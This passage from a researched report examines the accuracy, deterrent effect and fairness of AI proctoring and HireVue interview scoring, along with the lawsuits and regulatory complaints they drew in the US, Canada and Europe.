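Vendors usually say that a person checks for false flags. Duolingo, a language-learning company that runs an online English test, measured how well this works by planting false alerts. Its software analyzes typing rhythm for signs of copy-typing, or transcribing text from somewhere else. It flags about 1 percent of people who are not copying, and trained proctors then review the video.

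In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake alerts to 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong. The proctors, who did not know about the experiment, rejected only 50 percent of the alerts. Duolingo's guidelines had listed irregular typing as evidence that could support an alert, so proctors could use the same typing that raised a suspicion to confirm it. The company removed that item and told proctors not to uphold an alert without suspicious behavior on the video. In a second batch of 170 sessions, proctors rejected 71 percent of the fake alerts.

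The proctors were more careful with some nationalities than others. In the first experiment, they rejected 68 percent of the fake alerts on Western test takers (American, Canadian and French), 40 percent of those on Indian test takers and only 18 percent of those on Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, the figures rose to 87, 58 and 71 percent. Each group had between 15 and 30 people, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Western and Chinese test takers in the first experiment is too large to dismiss as chance.

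Human reviewers can correct some of the software's errors, but they can also add bias of their own. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own. Gender and age made no difference. Decisions based on AI alerts seemed less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgment alone, though the researchers said more study was needed.

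Duolingo's low false-positive rate probably protects honest test takers more than its proctors do. In the example of 1,000 people and 20 cheats, software that caught 80 percent of cheats and flagged 1 percent of honest people would produce 16 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. If proctors rejected 71 percent of the false alerts and 13 percent of the correct ones, about 14 correct and three false alerts would remain, so 82 percent of the remaining alerts would be correct. The 13 percent is the share of the software's real alerts that proctors rejected under the new guidelines, and some of those rejections were presumably correct.

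This may overstate how well proctors catch false alerts, because the fake alerts landed on randomly chosen people. The software's own mistakes fall on people whose typing resembles copying, perhaps because they pause often or look away to think, and a proctor would find these people harder to clear. Duolingo also pays people to review alerts, while in universities the job often fell to instructors. ProctorU found that only about one in ten instructors watched the videos.

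### Whether being watched deters cheating

Even useless flags might be worth having if students cheat less when they think someone is watching. Most of the Twente students believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, although it caught none of those who cheated. Bergmans and colleagues compared the software to a placebo. They also thought some crude methods, such as sitting together and openly collaborating, were so easy to detect that nobody in the experiment had tried them.

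Students generally score lower when they are proctored. Dendir and Maxwell compared 648 students in two online courses before and after webcam proctoring began, and average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with it. A meta-analysis of 49 studies described in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* found a smaller difference of 0.20 standard deviations. That would put an average unproctored test taker ahead of about 58 percent of proctored ones.

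Two studies that Bergmans and colleagues reviewed reached different conclusions about whether proctoring lowers scores by preventing cheating or by making honest students anxious. Alessio and colleagues found that unproctored students scored 14 percent higher and took twice as long, and suspected cheating. Hylton and colleagues found a gap of only 3 percent, with unproctored students taking 30 percent longer, and attributed it to anxiety under the camera. The extra time doesn't settle the question, because unproctored students could have spent it looking up answers or thinking without worrying about where their eyes were pointing.

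Dropouts also complicate the comparison. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues with 295 participants, 30 percent withdrew from the proctored test and 19 percent from the unproctored one. If the people who quit would have scored differently from those who stayed, proctoring would change the average score even if it didn't change how anyone behaved during the test.

Chan and Ahn compared the same students' scores on unproctored online exams and proctored in-person ones. Across 18 courses and about 2,000 students, the scores had a correlation of 0.59. They concluded that cheating was either not widespread or not very effective. The correlation suggests that the online exams still measured knowledge, but it would be the same if every student had gained ten points by cheating, because a correlation depends on how students compare with one another.

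A more convincing test is whether proctoring affects only the questions on which cheating would help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared math topics that AI chatbots could easily answer with graph-based topics, which were harder to give to a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, unproctored students' response times on the easily answered topics fell by about 1.1 percent a quarter relative to the graph topics, and the gap eventually reached 11.6 percent. Proctored tests showed no such change. Anxiety would not explain why the change began only when ChatGPT appeared or why it affected only some topics.

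This is good evidence that proctoring stops some people from using AI, though the reason could be either fear of detection or the locked browser. The study measured the effect of proctoring as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the software that analyzes faces and eye movements contributed.

Remote proctoring also seems to produce about the same scores as a supervised room. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring* found no significant difference between the two in a computer-based Dutch medical test, and an earlier study of more than 14,000 people found that scores overlapped heavily. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* looked for suspicious grade patterns in a Dutch economics program and found no convincing evidence that online proctored exams led to more cheating than exams in a hall. Scores could still be similar if cheating went undetected in both settings.

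The medical test paper attributed the effect to students' awareness of being watched, and expected the effect to fade as they learned to evade the software, unless the software improved. If awareness causes the effect, a simpler method might work as well. Bergmans and colleagues suggested having one person watch a small group of students live, with no recording. They expected this to deter casual cheats but miss technical ones, as Proctorio did, but they did not test it.

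## Complaints and lawsuits over interview scoring

A job applicant who thought an interview score was wrong had very little evidence to take to court. HireVue did not show applicants their scores, and outsiders could not examine its models. The usual way to challenge a hiring test under US discrimination law is to show that it has an adverse impact on a protected group. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job, which is when a court would normally consider whether the scores are valid. But rejected applicants know only their own result, so they can't work out any group's pass rate.

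None of the main challenges to HireVue got that far. The challengers relied instead on consumer law, a privacy law, a ban on lie detectors and disabled people's right to accommodations, which all required less evidence about the scores.

### EPIC's complaint to the FTC

EPIC made the first of these challenges by filing a complaint with the FTC on November 6, 2019, two weeks after The Washington Post's article about HireVue. It accused the company of deceptive and unfair business practices, both of which the FTC Act bans, and relied largely on HireVue's own public statements. EPIC did not need a rejected applicant as a client, because anyone can ask the FTC to act against a company. But the agency decides whether to act, and the person who complained can neither force it to act nor collect damages.

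EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) argues that HireVue deceived applicants in one sentence, which said that the company did not use facial recognition technology "or track facial features for identity recognition purposes." HireVue openly analyzed expressions. The FTC counts that as facial recognition, along with merely detecting a face's geometry, so by the agency's definition HireVue was using the technology it told applicants it didn't use.

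This argument is weaker than it looks, because the words "for identity recognition purposes" could limit the whole sentence. HireVue would then have been denying only that it identified people, which was probably true. EPIC left those words out when it quoted the denial on its web page about the case. But the FTC judges a statement by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, and some applicants must have thought this one meant that the software ignored their faces. The agency's definition of facial recognition doesn't settle what they understood, because it is broad enough to cover a camera's autofocus, which few people would call that.

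EPIC also cited the FTC's July 2019 finding that Facebook had misrepresented how much control people had over their facial data. That precedent was of limited use against HireVue, because Facebook had violated a 2011 FTC order and HireVue was under no such order.

EPIC also argued that HireVue's practices were unfair, a claim that did not depend on the meaning of "facial recognition". Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. EPIC said applicants lost privacy, since they could not consent to uses of their data that nobody explained to them, and lost money when a secret score kept them from getting work. It said they could not avoid these harms because hundreds of major employers used HireVue and applicants had no opt-out. As for benefits, EPIC said HireVue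 had failed to show any legitimate purpose for collecting the data, and that employers had other ways to assess people.

EPIC overstated the scale of the harm by saying that 700 companies relied on HireVue's assessments, when most of them used only the video software. The 100 or so that used the scoring could still reject a great many people. EPIC also said that HireVue had not ensured that its assessments were accurate, reliable or valid. EPIC had no scores to test, so it could say only that the company had not proved that they were.

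The complaint relied partly on two sets of international AI principles, both of which call for people to be able to understand or challenge automated decisions about them. One came from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the US government had endorsed it. The other, the Universal Guidelines for AI, had the support of more than 250 experts and 60 organizations. But the FTC Act allows the agency to treat public policy only as supporting evidence of unfairness, not as the main basis for finding it, so the principles could not establish unfairness on their own.

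EPIC asked the FTC for an investigation of HireVue and an injunction. According to LexBlog, it also wanted the FTC to make the company disclose more about its confidential algorithms. There is no public sign that the agency did any of this. EPIC's case page lists no action, though EPIC seems to have updated it little since 2019. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated HireVue and closed the matter without announcing it.

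HireVue stopped using facial analysis four months after EPIC's complaint. EPIC (2021) noted that the company announced the change a year after the complaint and acknowledged the public outcry. The timing of the change is consistent with EPIC's pressure having helped, but press criticism began in the same weeks as the complaint, and the feature added little to most of HireVue's predictions. Outsiders cannot tell which factor mattered most.

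### The Illinois biometric law

Unlike the FTC Act, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, lets applicants sue the company themselves. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Willner and Murphy (2022) note in *Class Action Targeting Video Interview Technology Reminds Employers of Testing Risks* that it also covers any information based on one of these if a company uses it to identify someone.

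The legislature reasoned that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. A company that collects this kind of data must therefore tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release from them. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and it generally needs consent to share it.

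The law lets people claim $1,000 from a company that violates their rights through negligence, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. This appeals to rejected applicants because they don't have to show that the software was inaccurate or biased, or that they would otherwise have got the job. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, calls the law the most powerful of its kind in the country.

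### Deyerler v. HireVue

Around September 2019, Kristen Deyerler applied for a job with the tutoring company Varsity Tutors and interviewed through HireVue. On January 27, 2022, she filed a class action in a state court in Chicago. Her lawyers argued in *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (Gerbie, Kingsbury and Heldut, 2022) that HireVue had scanned her facial geometry without written notice, a release or a public deletion policy. They wrote that complying would have taken only "a single, signed sheet of paper". As evidence that HireVue scanned faces, they cited a company white paper and the 29 percent figure that its chief psychologist had given The Washington Post.

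The case moved to federal court, and five more applicants joined it. HireVue first argued that nine of the ten interviews in the suit had collected no visual data, as Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022) reported. Richard Simmons, a former HireVue executive, later told the court that most customers did not use the optional scoring tool. He said that Max Ellithorpe, who had applied to a health insurer, was the only one of the six plaintiffs to have had an interview that used it.

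If Simmons was right, the software never scored Deyerler, the named plaintiff. That doesn't necessarily make her complaint frivolous. Applicants see only a question and a webcam picture, so she had little means of finding out before she sued.

Judge Jeremy Daniel's ruling of February 26, 2024, in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* shows how much this secrecy mattered at the start of a case. Daniel, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, considered Simmons's statement when deciding whether a court in Illinois had power over a company based in Utah. He concluded that it did, because HireVue had knowingly sold its software to an insurer with headquarters in Chicago. But he had to ignore the statement when deciding whether the privacy claims could go ahead, because a judge who is asked to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only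 whether they would add up to a violation.

Daniel dismissed only the claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data. He reasoned that its customers paid for software and that the plaintiffs had not shown that it made money from their facial data itself. He allowed the claims about consent, the deletion policy and passing data to storage companies to proceed.

Daniel also declined to accept several other defenses. HireVue argued that Illinois's separate law on AI video interviews applied in place of the biometric law, but he saw no sign that the legislature meant one to replace the other. HireVue also claimed an exemption meant for financial institutions because it worked for health insurers. Daniel called that argument "apparently novel" and said it was too early to decide. He also said it was too early to decide HireVue's argument that any data it stored was outside Illinois, since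 the applicants said they had been sitting at webcams inside the state.

The most important disagreement was over whether a company can break the biometric law without identifying anybody. HireVue argued that facial scans used only to assess applicants were not biometric identifiers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. This was essentially its defense against EPIC. Daniel answered that the statute lists face geometry by name. The plaintiffs alleged that HireVue had collected it, which was enough at that stage.

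Both sides had reasonable readings of the statute. The plaintiffs' followed its wording, while HireVue's better fit the legislature's concern about identity theft, since a thief can't do much with a record showing that someone smiled for two seconds. But software generally has to locate points around the mouth and eyes before it can measure a smile, and a detailed enough map of those points might distinguish one person from another. Deciding the case properly would have required knowing exactly what HireVue computed and whether it kept that data.

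Other courts have since disagreed with a purely literal reading. Later in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim against Meta because the plaintiff's face scan could not be used to identify him. Ferrero treats that decision, *Zellmer v. Meta*, as the most significant of several in 2023 and 2024 that favored companies, largely for the first time, though it was not binding in Illinois. In a later case about voice recordings, a federal court in California refused to rule for Meta before trial. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the lesson is that companies face a risk if their data could identify people, even if they never use it that way. On that view, HireVue's promise not to identify anyone would not have protected it.

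In November 2025, Judge Daniel refused for the second time to dismiss the HireVue case, after the plaintiffs had revised their complaint to cover voices as well as faces. Two months later, the three remaining applicants and the company jointly dropped the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The case ended after four years without a court deciding whether HireVue had collected biometric data.

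### The $3.75 million settlement

On June 25, 2026, an Illinois state court judge in Lake County gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement fund. According to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers people who were in Illinois when they completed a HireVue interview involving certain models between January 27, 2017, and June 25, 2026. The opening date is exactly five years before Deyerler sued. The closing date has no practical effect, because HireVue had retired those models long before.

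People qualify only if their HireVue interview involved one of the models that allegedly analyzed applicants' faces or voices. Those identified from HireVue's records received an email with a login for the claims site. For many of them, the email was probably the first sign that their interview had involved such software.

Each successful claimant could expect about $150, depending on how many people filed claims. The lawyers could ask for up to a third of the fund, or $1.25 million, and the three class representatives for up to $6,000 each. If the court granted those amounts in full, about $2.48 million would remain before administrative costs, enough to pay some 16,500 people $150 each. A $150 payment is 15 percent of what the law provides for a single negligent violation. A discount that large isn't surprising, because the plaintiffs could have lost the whole case on the question of identification.

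HireVue denies breaking the law or collecting biometric data covered by it. The settlement is not an admission, and no court has found against the company. The judge scheduled a hearing on final approval for October 28, 2026. The outcome had not been widely reported by early December.

These claims concerned permission to collect data, not the quality of the scores. The Illinois law required a signed release however accurate the scores were, so a company with worthless scores could have complied. The release may not protect applicants much, because the law accepts one that an employee signs as a condition of employment, and most people who want a job will sign a form to get an interview. Claimants could apply for a payment, but the process did not give them a way to have their job applications reconsidered.

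### Baker v. CVS

Brendan Baker's suit against the pharmacy chain CVS relied on a much older kind of law. Massachusetts bars employers from requiring lie detector tests and makes them include a notice of the ban in job applications. The ban covers polygraphs, other devices and written exams if someone uses the results to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion about a person's honesty.

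Baker applied for a supply chain job at CVS in January 2021. According to New England Biz Law Update (2024), CVS allegedly had applicants record answers to questions through HireVue, including one about integrity. Baker did not get the job. According to HR Dive, he said he later learned that HireVue had analyzed the interview using technology from Affectiva, a company known for emotion recognition. He also said CVS gave him no way to opt out or challenge the assessment.

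One of the disputed models may still have scored Baker's interview, even though HireVue said it had stopped analyzing faces the March before he applied. By its own account in the Illinois settlement, the company only began phasing out those models in 2020 and did not retire the last of them until February 2023. The available court rulings don't establish which model scored his interview.

Baker's theory did not require him to show that the software could detect lies, because Massachusetts's ban on lie detectors applies whether or not they work. Any claim that an interview could assess integrity would have helped him. But his theory was hard to limit, because a human interviewer who asks about integrity also forms an opinion about the applicant's honesty, and nobody thinks that makes an ordinary interview a lie detector test. Baker would have had to show that scoring the answers with software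 was different.

The court did not reach that question. CVS asked Judge Patti Saris to dismiss only Baker's claim about the missing notice, arguing that it had not caused him the concrete harm that federal courts require. She refused in February 2024, so he could pursue all his claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024). The notice would not have told Baker that a HireVue interview was a lie detector test, she wrote in a passage quoted by ArentFox Schiff, but it "would have primed him to view the interview more critically."

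That overstates the effect of a line of small print on a job applicant. It did, however, recognize that people can be harmed by entering an assessment without knowing they have grounds to object.

The case ended that July. Baker had proposed a class action but settled only his individual claims, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024). Other CVS applicants therefore got no ruling and apparently no money.

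The suit changed employers' paperwork more than their software. According to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), nobody had tried to enforce the notice requirement for nearly 40 years. Then, in April 2023, one law firm sued CVS and the retailer TJX, though it dropped the TJX case within weeks. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* reports that complaints over missing notices increased after Saris's ruling. Employers who leave out the notice may owe at least $500 per violation, plus the applicant's legal fees. Applicants can sue over a missing notice even if the employer used no lie detector, so an employer can prevent these suits by adding a short paragraph to its application form and go on scoring interviews as before.

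### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged a promotion interview at Intuit on behalf of a deaf and Indigenous employee who said she had not been able to take it on equal terms. According to Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025), the allegations were that Intuit used a HireVue platform that scored candidates' performance, and that parts of its audio had no subtitles. Intuit allegedly refused her request for captions written by a person and did not promote her.

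The ACLU filed its complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Workers generally have to file a complaint with the EEOC before they can sue under federal job discrimination law.

The claim about captions is easier to prove than almost any other claim an applicant could make about a scored interview. US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations unless that would cause undue hardship. The main evidence would be a request and a refusal, both of which the employee witnessed. She would not need statistics on other candidates or access to the scoring model. Intuit could still argue that the help it offered was adequate, or that a different accommodation would have worked as well.

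Captions would have helped her understand the questions but would not have helped the software process her answers. HireVue now bases its scores on a transcript of the applicant's answers. If speech recognition makes more mistakes with a deaf person's speech, the model will score words the person never said. Dropping facial analysis does not prevent this kind of error. A far more extreme case came from a different company, MyInterview, which produced a personality assessment from garbled German.

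Transcription errors could also raise the question of whether a score measures something the job requires, which the other cases did not address. US disability law restricts tests that screen out disabled people unless the employer can show that the tests are related to the job. A high level of agreement with human raters would not be enough by itself to show this.

The allegations were still untested in early December 2026, and no result had become public. Federal law bars the EEOC from making discrimination charges public, so outsiders usually learn the result only if a party announces it or goes to court.

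Applicants have begun to sue other companies over the same concerns. A suit filed in Chicago in December 2025, *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025), accuses MarketStar, which runs sales teams for other businesses, of screening applicants with discriminatory AI assessments from the consulting firm Aon. Job seekers suing Workday, which makes recruitment software, are further along in court. They claim that its tools disadvantage people by race, age and disability.

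## Complaints, lawsuits and rulings over exam proctoring

Students accused of cheating knew what the accusation was and could usually contest it within the university. The disputes that reached courts and regulators were mostly about what a university may film in a student's bedroom, which data it may collect, what critics may publish about the software, and whether software that struggles to detect a Black student's face discriminates against her. Hardly any were about whether the software had flagged a student correctly.

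Students with a grievance about Proctorio or Respondus often had to bring it against their own university. Constitutional, privacy and equality law place most of their duties on the institution that picks the software, sets the exam rules and tells students to comply. Vendors had likewise said that their customers made all the decisions.

### Complaints to officials about the vendors

On December 9, 2020, a year after its HireVue complaint, EPIC asked the attorney general of the District of Columbia to investigate Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. These were the most widely used firms in a survey EPIC cited, and 65 percent of the institutions surveyed used Respondus. According to EPIC's *In re Online Test Proctoring Companies* (2020), the five collected more data than they needed, judged students with secret and unproven AI, and overstated how reliably they caught cheating.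 EPIC also accused Proctorio and Honorlock of misdescribing their use of facial recognition.

EPIC had more leverage this time because the District's consumer law lets public-interest groups sue, while only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. On the day it filed, EPIC warned all five firms that it was prepared to sue unless they limited their data collection, met basic standards for trustworthy AI and accepted annual outside audits.

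The facial recognition charge repeated EPIC's argument against HireVue, that the FTC counts even face detection as facial recognition. The argument was less convincing here because Honorlock had told students that its software "only detects that there is a clear human face in the webcam." That is a fairly plain description of face detection, so a student who read it would not have been misled by the label.

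EPIC had stronger evidence about what the firms did with recordings. ProctorU promised to use test takers' personal information only to run their exams, yet its chief executive had described a "Hall of Fame" video of alleged cheating. Running an exam doesn't require such a video, and it would be hard to make one without showing recognizable students. Respondus said that only instructors could view recordings together with students' identifying information, but its terms allowed it to share random samples of recordings with outside researchers. Both statements could be true if the researchers received the recordings without names, though students can also be identified by their faces.

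EPIC's evidence that the software was unreliable came from students, who reported groundless accusations and software that handled darker skin or unusual movements badly. It argued that these reports justified an investigation, which requires less evidence than proving that the systems did not work. It also argued that the software harmed students even if it never flagged them, because hours of video from inside a home can reveal a student's disabilities and family life. EPIC's account of the case lists no action by the attorney general and no lawsuit by EPIC.

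Six days before EPIC filed its complaint, six US senators wrote to ExamSoft, Proctorio and ProctorU. They asked how each firm made sure its monitoring was accurate for students of every skin tone, students in headscarves and disabled students. They also asked how many complaints each firm had received and what it did with recordings. All three firms replied, though they were not required to.

ProctorU wrote that it had administered 4.4 million tests in 2020 and received fewer than 15 inquiries about facial recognition, or less than one per 290,000 tests. It added that most of them came from a technical fault it had fixed in October, and that an internal investigation had found no link with race or gender. EFF called the low number of inquiries very unlikely. The number may well be accurate, but it is a poor measure of how often the check failed, since a student who got through on the fourth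 try after moving a lamp would probably have blamed the lighting and started the exam without contacting ProctorU.

EFF also noted that ProctorU's response to the senators left out a data breach affecting nearly 500,000 users and a lawsuit that some of them had brought under the Illinois biometric law. According to the suit, the breach included biometric data dating back to 2012. ProctorU had told the senators that it kept exam video for no longer than two years, which could be accurate if the older data was something other than video.

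In *Responding to Senators*, a published summary of ExamSoft's reply, chief executive Sebastian Vos wrote that the company's exam program protected exams by restricting the student's device, "not by monitoring their environment." This was true of the basic program, but in the next paragraph he described two optional features that record audio and video for software and human proctors to review. Two months earlier, the videos of thousands of California bar applicants had been flagged. Asked about disabled students, Vos wrote about extra time and web accessibility standards. EFF pointed out that ExamSoft had said nothing about students whose disabilities make them move in ways the software flags.

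Proctorio conceded that its face and gaze detection might not work if something significantly blocked the webcam's view of a student's face. It also wrote that it did not use biometrics in any part of its product.

Unlike the senators, EFF asked the companies how many videos were reviewed by a person and how many flags those reviewers dismissed. All three firms had defended their software by saying that people checked its output, and these figures would have shown whether that was true.

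### Suits over criticism of the software

In the longest of these disputes, Proctorio sued Ian Linkletter, then a remote learning specialist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), which used its software. In 2020 Linkletter posted tweets criticizing Proctorio, some of them with links to the company's training videos for instructors. The videos were unlisted, so they did not come up in searches, but anyone with the link could watch them. The company alleged copyright infringement, breach of confidence and getting around the technical measures that protected its material. It also won an interim injunction that, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of the case, barred Linkletter from downloading or sharing information from Proctorio's Help Centre or its Academy, the site for instructors, and from encouraging others to do so.

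Proctorio's relations with its critics at UBC were already bad. That July its chief executive, Mike Olsen, had posted a student's support chat on Reddit during an argument about the service. EFF treated the suit as part of the same pattern and called its central claim, that linking to viewable videos could infringe copyright, a "bizarre legal theory."

Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under a 2019 British Columbia law that targets SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are meant to silence critics. The defendant must first show that the suit arises from something they said on a matter of public interest. The plaintiff must then show grounds to believe that its claims have substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defense. It must also show that it suffered harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting what the defendant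 said.

On March 11, 2022, Justice Warren Milman mostly refused Linkletter's anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio's lawsuit. He dismissed the claim about technical measures and one about a screenshot of the Academy, according to *Linkletter considering appeal after anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio lawsuit mostly refused*, a report in UBC's student newspaper, The Ubyssey. He let the claims over seven tweets with links to the videos proceed and narrowed the injunction.

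The ruling on links matters to anyone who writes about software whose documentation isn't public. According to the law firm Cassels (2022), sharing a link to protected material can infringe copyright, particularly if the link brings the material to a "new public." Canadian law has an exception for noncommercial user-generated content, but it covers only people who use existing material to create something new, which sharing a bare link doesn't do.

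In *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* (2023), three judges of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed Linkletter's appeal on April 19. The Supreme Court of Canada did not take the case further. The courts decided that Proctorio's remaining claims were solid enough to go to trial, but not whether Linkletter had broken the law. Getting that far had taken more than two and a half years. A critic deciding whether to post a link would probably worry at least as much about that delay as about the verdict.

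Erik Johnson, a student in Ohio who researched software security, posted snippets of Proctorio's code on Twitter to support his criticism of it. Proctorio had the posts removed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners send takedown notices to websites. Under the same law, someone who knowingly misrepresents that a post infringes can be liable for damages. In April 2021 EFF sued Proctorio on Johnson's behalf, arguing that quoting code to criticize it was fair use.

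Proctorio and Johnson settled in March 2022, so no court ruled on whether he had been entitled to quote the company's code. The statement in Proctorio's *Legal Update*, made on behalf of both sides, rejects the idea that camera-based technology by itself makes a company or an algorithm "racist." It also denies that Proctorio's executives had a prurient interest in teenagers.

### The scan of a student's bedroom

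The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, but only by the government. Cleveland State University is public, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* points out, so the ban applied to its room scan. It would not have applied to the same scan by a private university.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's ruling in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a chemistry student, Ogletree, objected in January 2021 to a line in a course syllabus that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings. The professor removed it three days later. About two hours before a remote exam in February, the testing office emailed Ogletree to say that the proctor would be checking the student's surroundings after all. Ogletree replied that confidential tax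 documents were lying around the work area and there was not enough time to put them away.

Ogletree complied when the proctor asked for the scan, which lasted less than a minute and perhaps as little as ten seconds. The proctor later testified that she had seen no tax documents. But the bedroom was the only suitable place for the test in a home shared with three relatives, other students taking the test could see the scan, and the university's outside vendor kept the recording. A human proctor requested this scan, but the university also used Respondus and Honorlock, whose recorded instructions both included a room scan.

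Judge Philip Calabrese first had to decide whether the room scan was a search. Cleveland State argued that such scans were now routine and that nobody else had complained. It relied on a case in which the Supreme Court had allowed police to look for marijuana plants from an airplane, because flights were so common that the gardener couldn't expect privacy from above. Calabrese answered that anyone in public airspace can see a garden, but nobody can see into a bedroom without an invitation or a warrant. He also reasoned that a student could reasonably object to the scans even if most others accepted them.

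The university's better precedent was *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that caseworkers' visits to the homes of people on welfare were not searches, since a recipient could refuse and would only lose the benefit. Cleveland State said its scan was gentler because no official entered the home and a student who refused would at worst lose credit for one exam. Calabrese rejected the comparison because the welfare rule had applied to every recipient. At Cleveland State, whether a student had to scan a room depended on the professor and the proctor, and the consequences of refusing were unclear.

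An unannounced look into a home can still be constitutional if it is reasonable. When a search has a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement, courts weigh the person's privacy and the degree of intrusion against the government's interest and how well the search serves it. Calabrese accepted that the intrusion was slight and that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim. But the scan took place in a home, and Ogletree was an adult, whereas the school drug-testing cases the university cited involved children in the school's care. Ogletree had also cited health risks that ruled out coming to campus during the pandemic, and had good reason to think the professor had dropped the requirement.

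Cleveland State had little evidence that room scans worked. Ogletree argued that a student could keep notes or a phone in another room, and that the university could use monitoring software instead. The university, which was paying for two such programs at the time, replied that monitoring software would not detect or deter cheating as a room scan did, and that some programs were inappropriate for students with disabilities.

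Ogletree also argued that scans could hardly be essential if the university left them to each professor's discretion. Calabrese similarly found that sporadic, discretionary use could not show that scans were effective at protecting exams. That gives universities an awkward incentive to scan more, since scanning every student's bedroom might look better on this point than scanning a few.

The judge ruled for Ogletree in August 2022 and amended the decision that December. The order barred Cleveland State from scanning Ogletree's room unless it got his express consent or offered a reasonable alternative. The order covered nobody else, partly because no other student had objected. Ogletree could not collect damages, because the Constitution protects state bodies from most such claims in federal court.

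Both sides appealed the ruling, and the appeal closed on December 4, 2023, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, a service that tracks federal cases. According to Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, the ruling was vacated for procedural reasons. A vacated ruling has no legal force, though another judge may still find its reasoning persuasive.

Benne notes that the court never examined whether Ogletree had consented by turning the camera around, a gap that a future university would surely exploit. He suggests that judges should consider a teacher's power over a student and require that the student knew about the right to refuse. Cleveland State would have struggled to meet that test. The proctor testified that she would have let a student who refused take the exam and then told the professor, but she knew of no policy on this and no student had ever refused.

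### Data protection rulings in Europe

European students could challenge proctoring under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) without showing that anyone had searched their homes. The GDPR applies to both public and private universities. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose, and sets stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people. The main duties fall on the "controller," whoever decides why and how to use the data. For an online exam, that is normally the university, and the vendor acts on its instructions.

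The first important ruling favored the universities. Student representatives at the University of Amsterdam, together with a student, asked a court to stop the university from using Proctorio, arguing that the student council should have had a vote on the decision and that the monitoring violated students' privacy. The Amsterdam District Court rejected both arguments on June 11, 2020. On privacy, it accepted that holding exams and awarding diplomas was part of the university's public task, a legal basis that does not depend on students' consent. It also accepted that the pandemic had made some form of remote supervision necessary. An appeal court upheld the result a year later.

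The timing helped the university considerably. Its exam halls were closed in June 2020, so the students had to explain how else it could supervise large exams, and a judge in urgent proceedings was unlikely to redesign the exams. The argument that online proctoring is necessary gets weaker once exam halls reopen.

Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in September 2021 over its use of Respondus proctoring software. The case began with a student's complaint. The authority found that Bocconi had not told students clearly enough what the software did with their data, had no valid legal basis for processing biometric data, and had not adequately protected the data it sent to the United States. Bocconi had relied on students' consent, which carries little weight when students who refuse can't take the exam.

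The university challenged the decision, and in May 2024 Italy's Court of Cassation sided with the authority on the central question, treating the software's analysis of students' images as biometric processing. The ruling mattered to the whole industry because vendors had maintained for years that software that only flagged unusual moments in a video did not handle biometrics, as Proctorio had told the US senators.

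In France, the distance-learning institute of Université Paris 8 planned to use TestWe, a program that could check identity by facial recognition and analyze students' behavior on camera. Students challenged the plan with the support of La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group. On December 14, 2022, the administrative court in Montreuil provisionally suspended it because the judge had serious doubts that the monitoring complied with the GDPR's rule that data must be limited to what is necessary. The suspension was not a final finding that the university had broken the law.

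Students in Amsterdam lost when they challenged online proctoring as a whole. Students won with narrower challenges over a missing notice, a missing legal basis or a kind of analysis that the exam did not need. The GDPR also requires the university, as data controller, to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a student could win without knowing how the software worked. For the same reason, these wins did not establish how accurate the software was.

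### Robin Pocornie and the burden of proof

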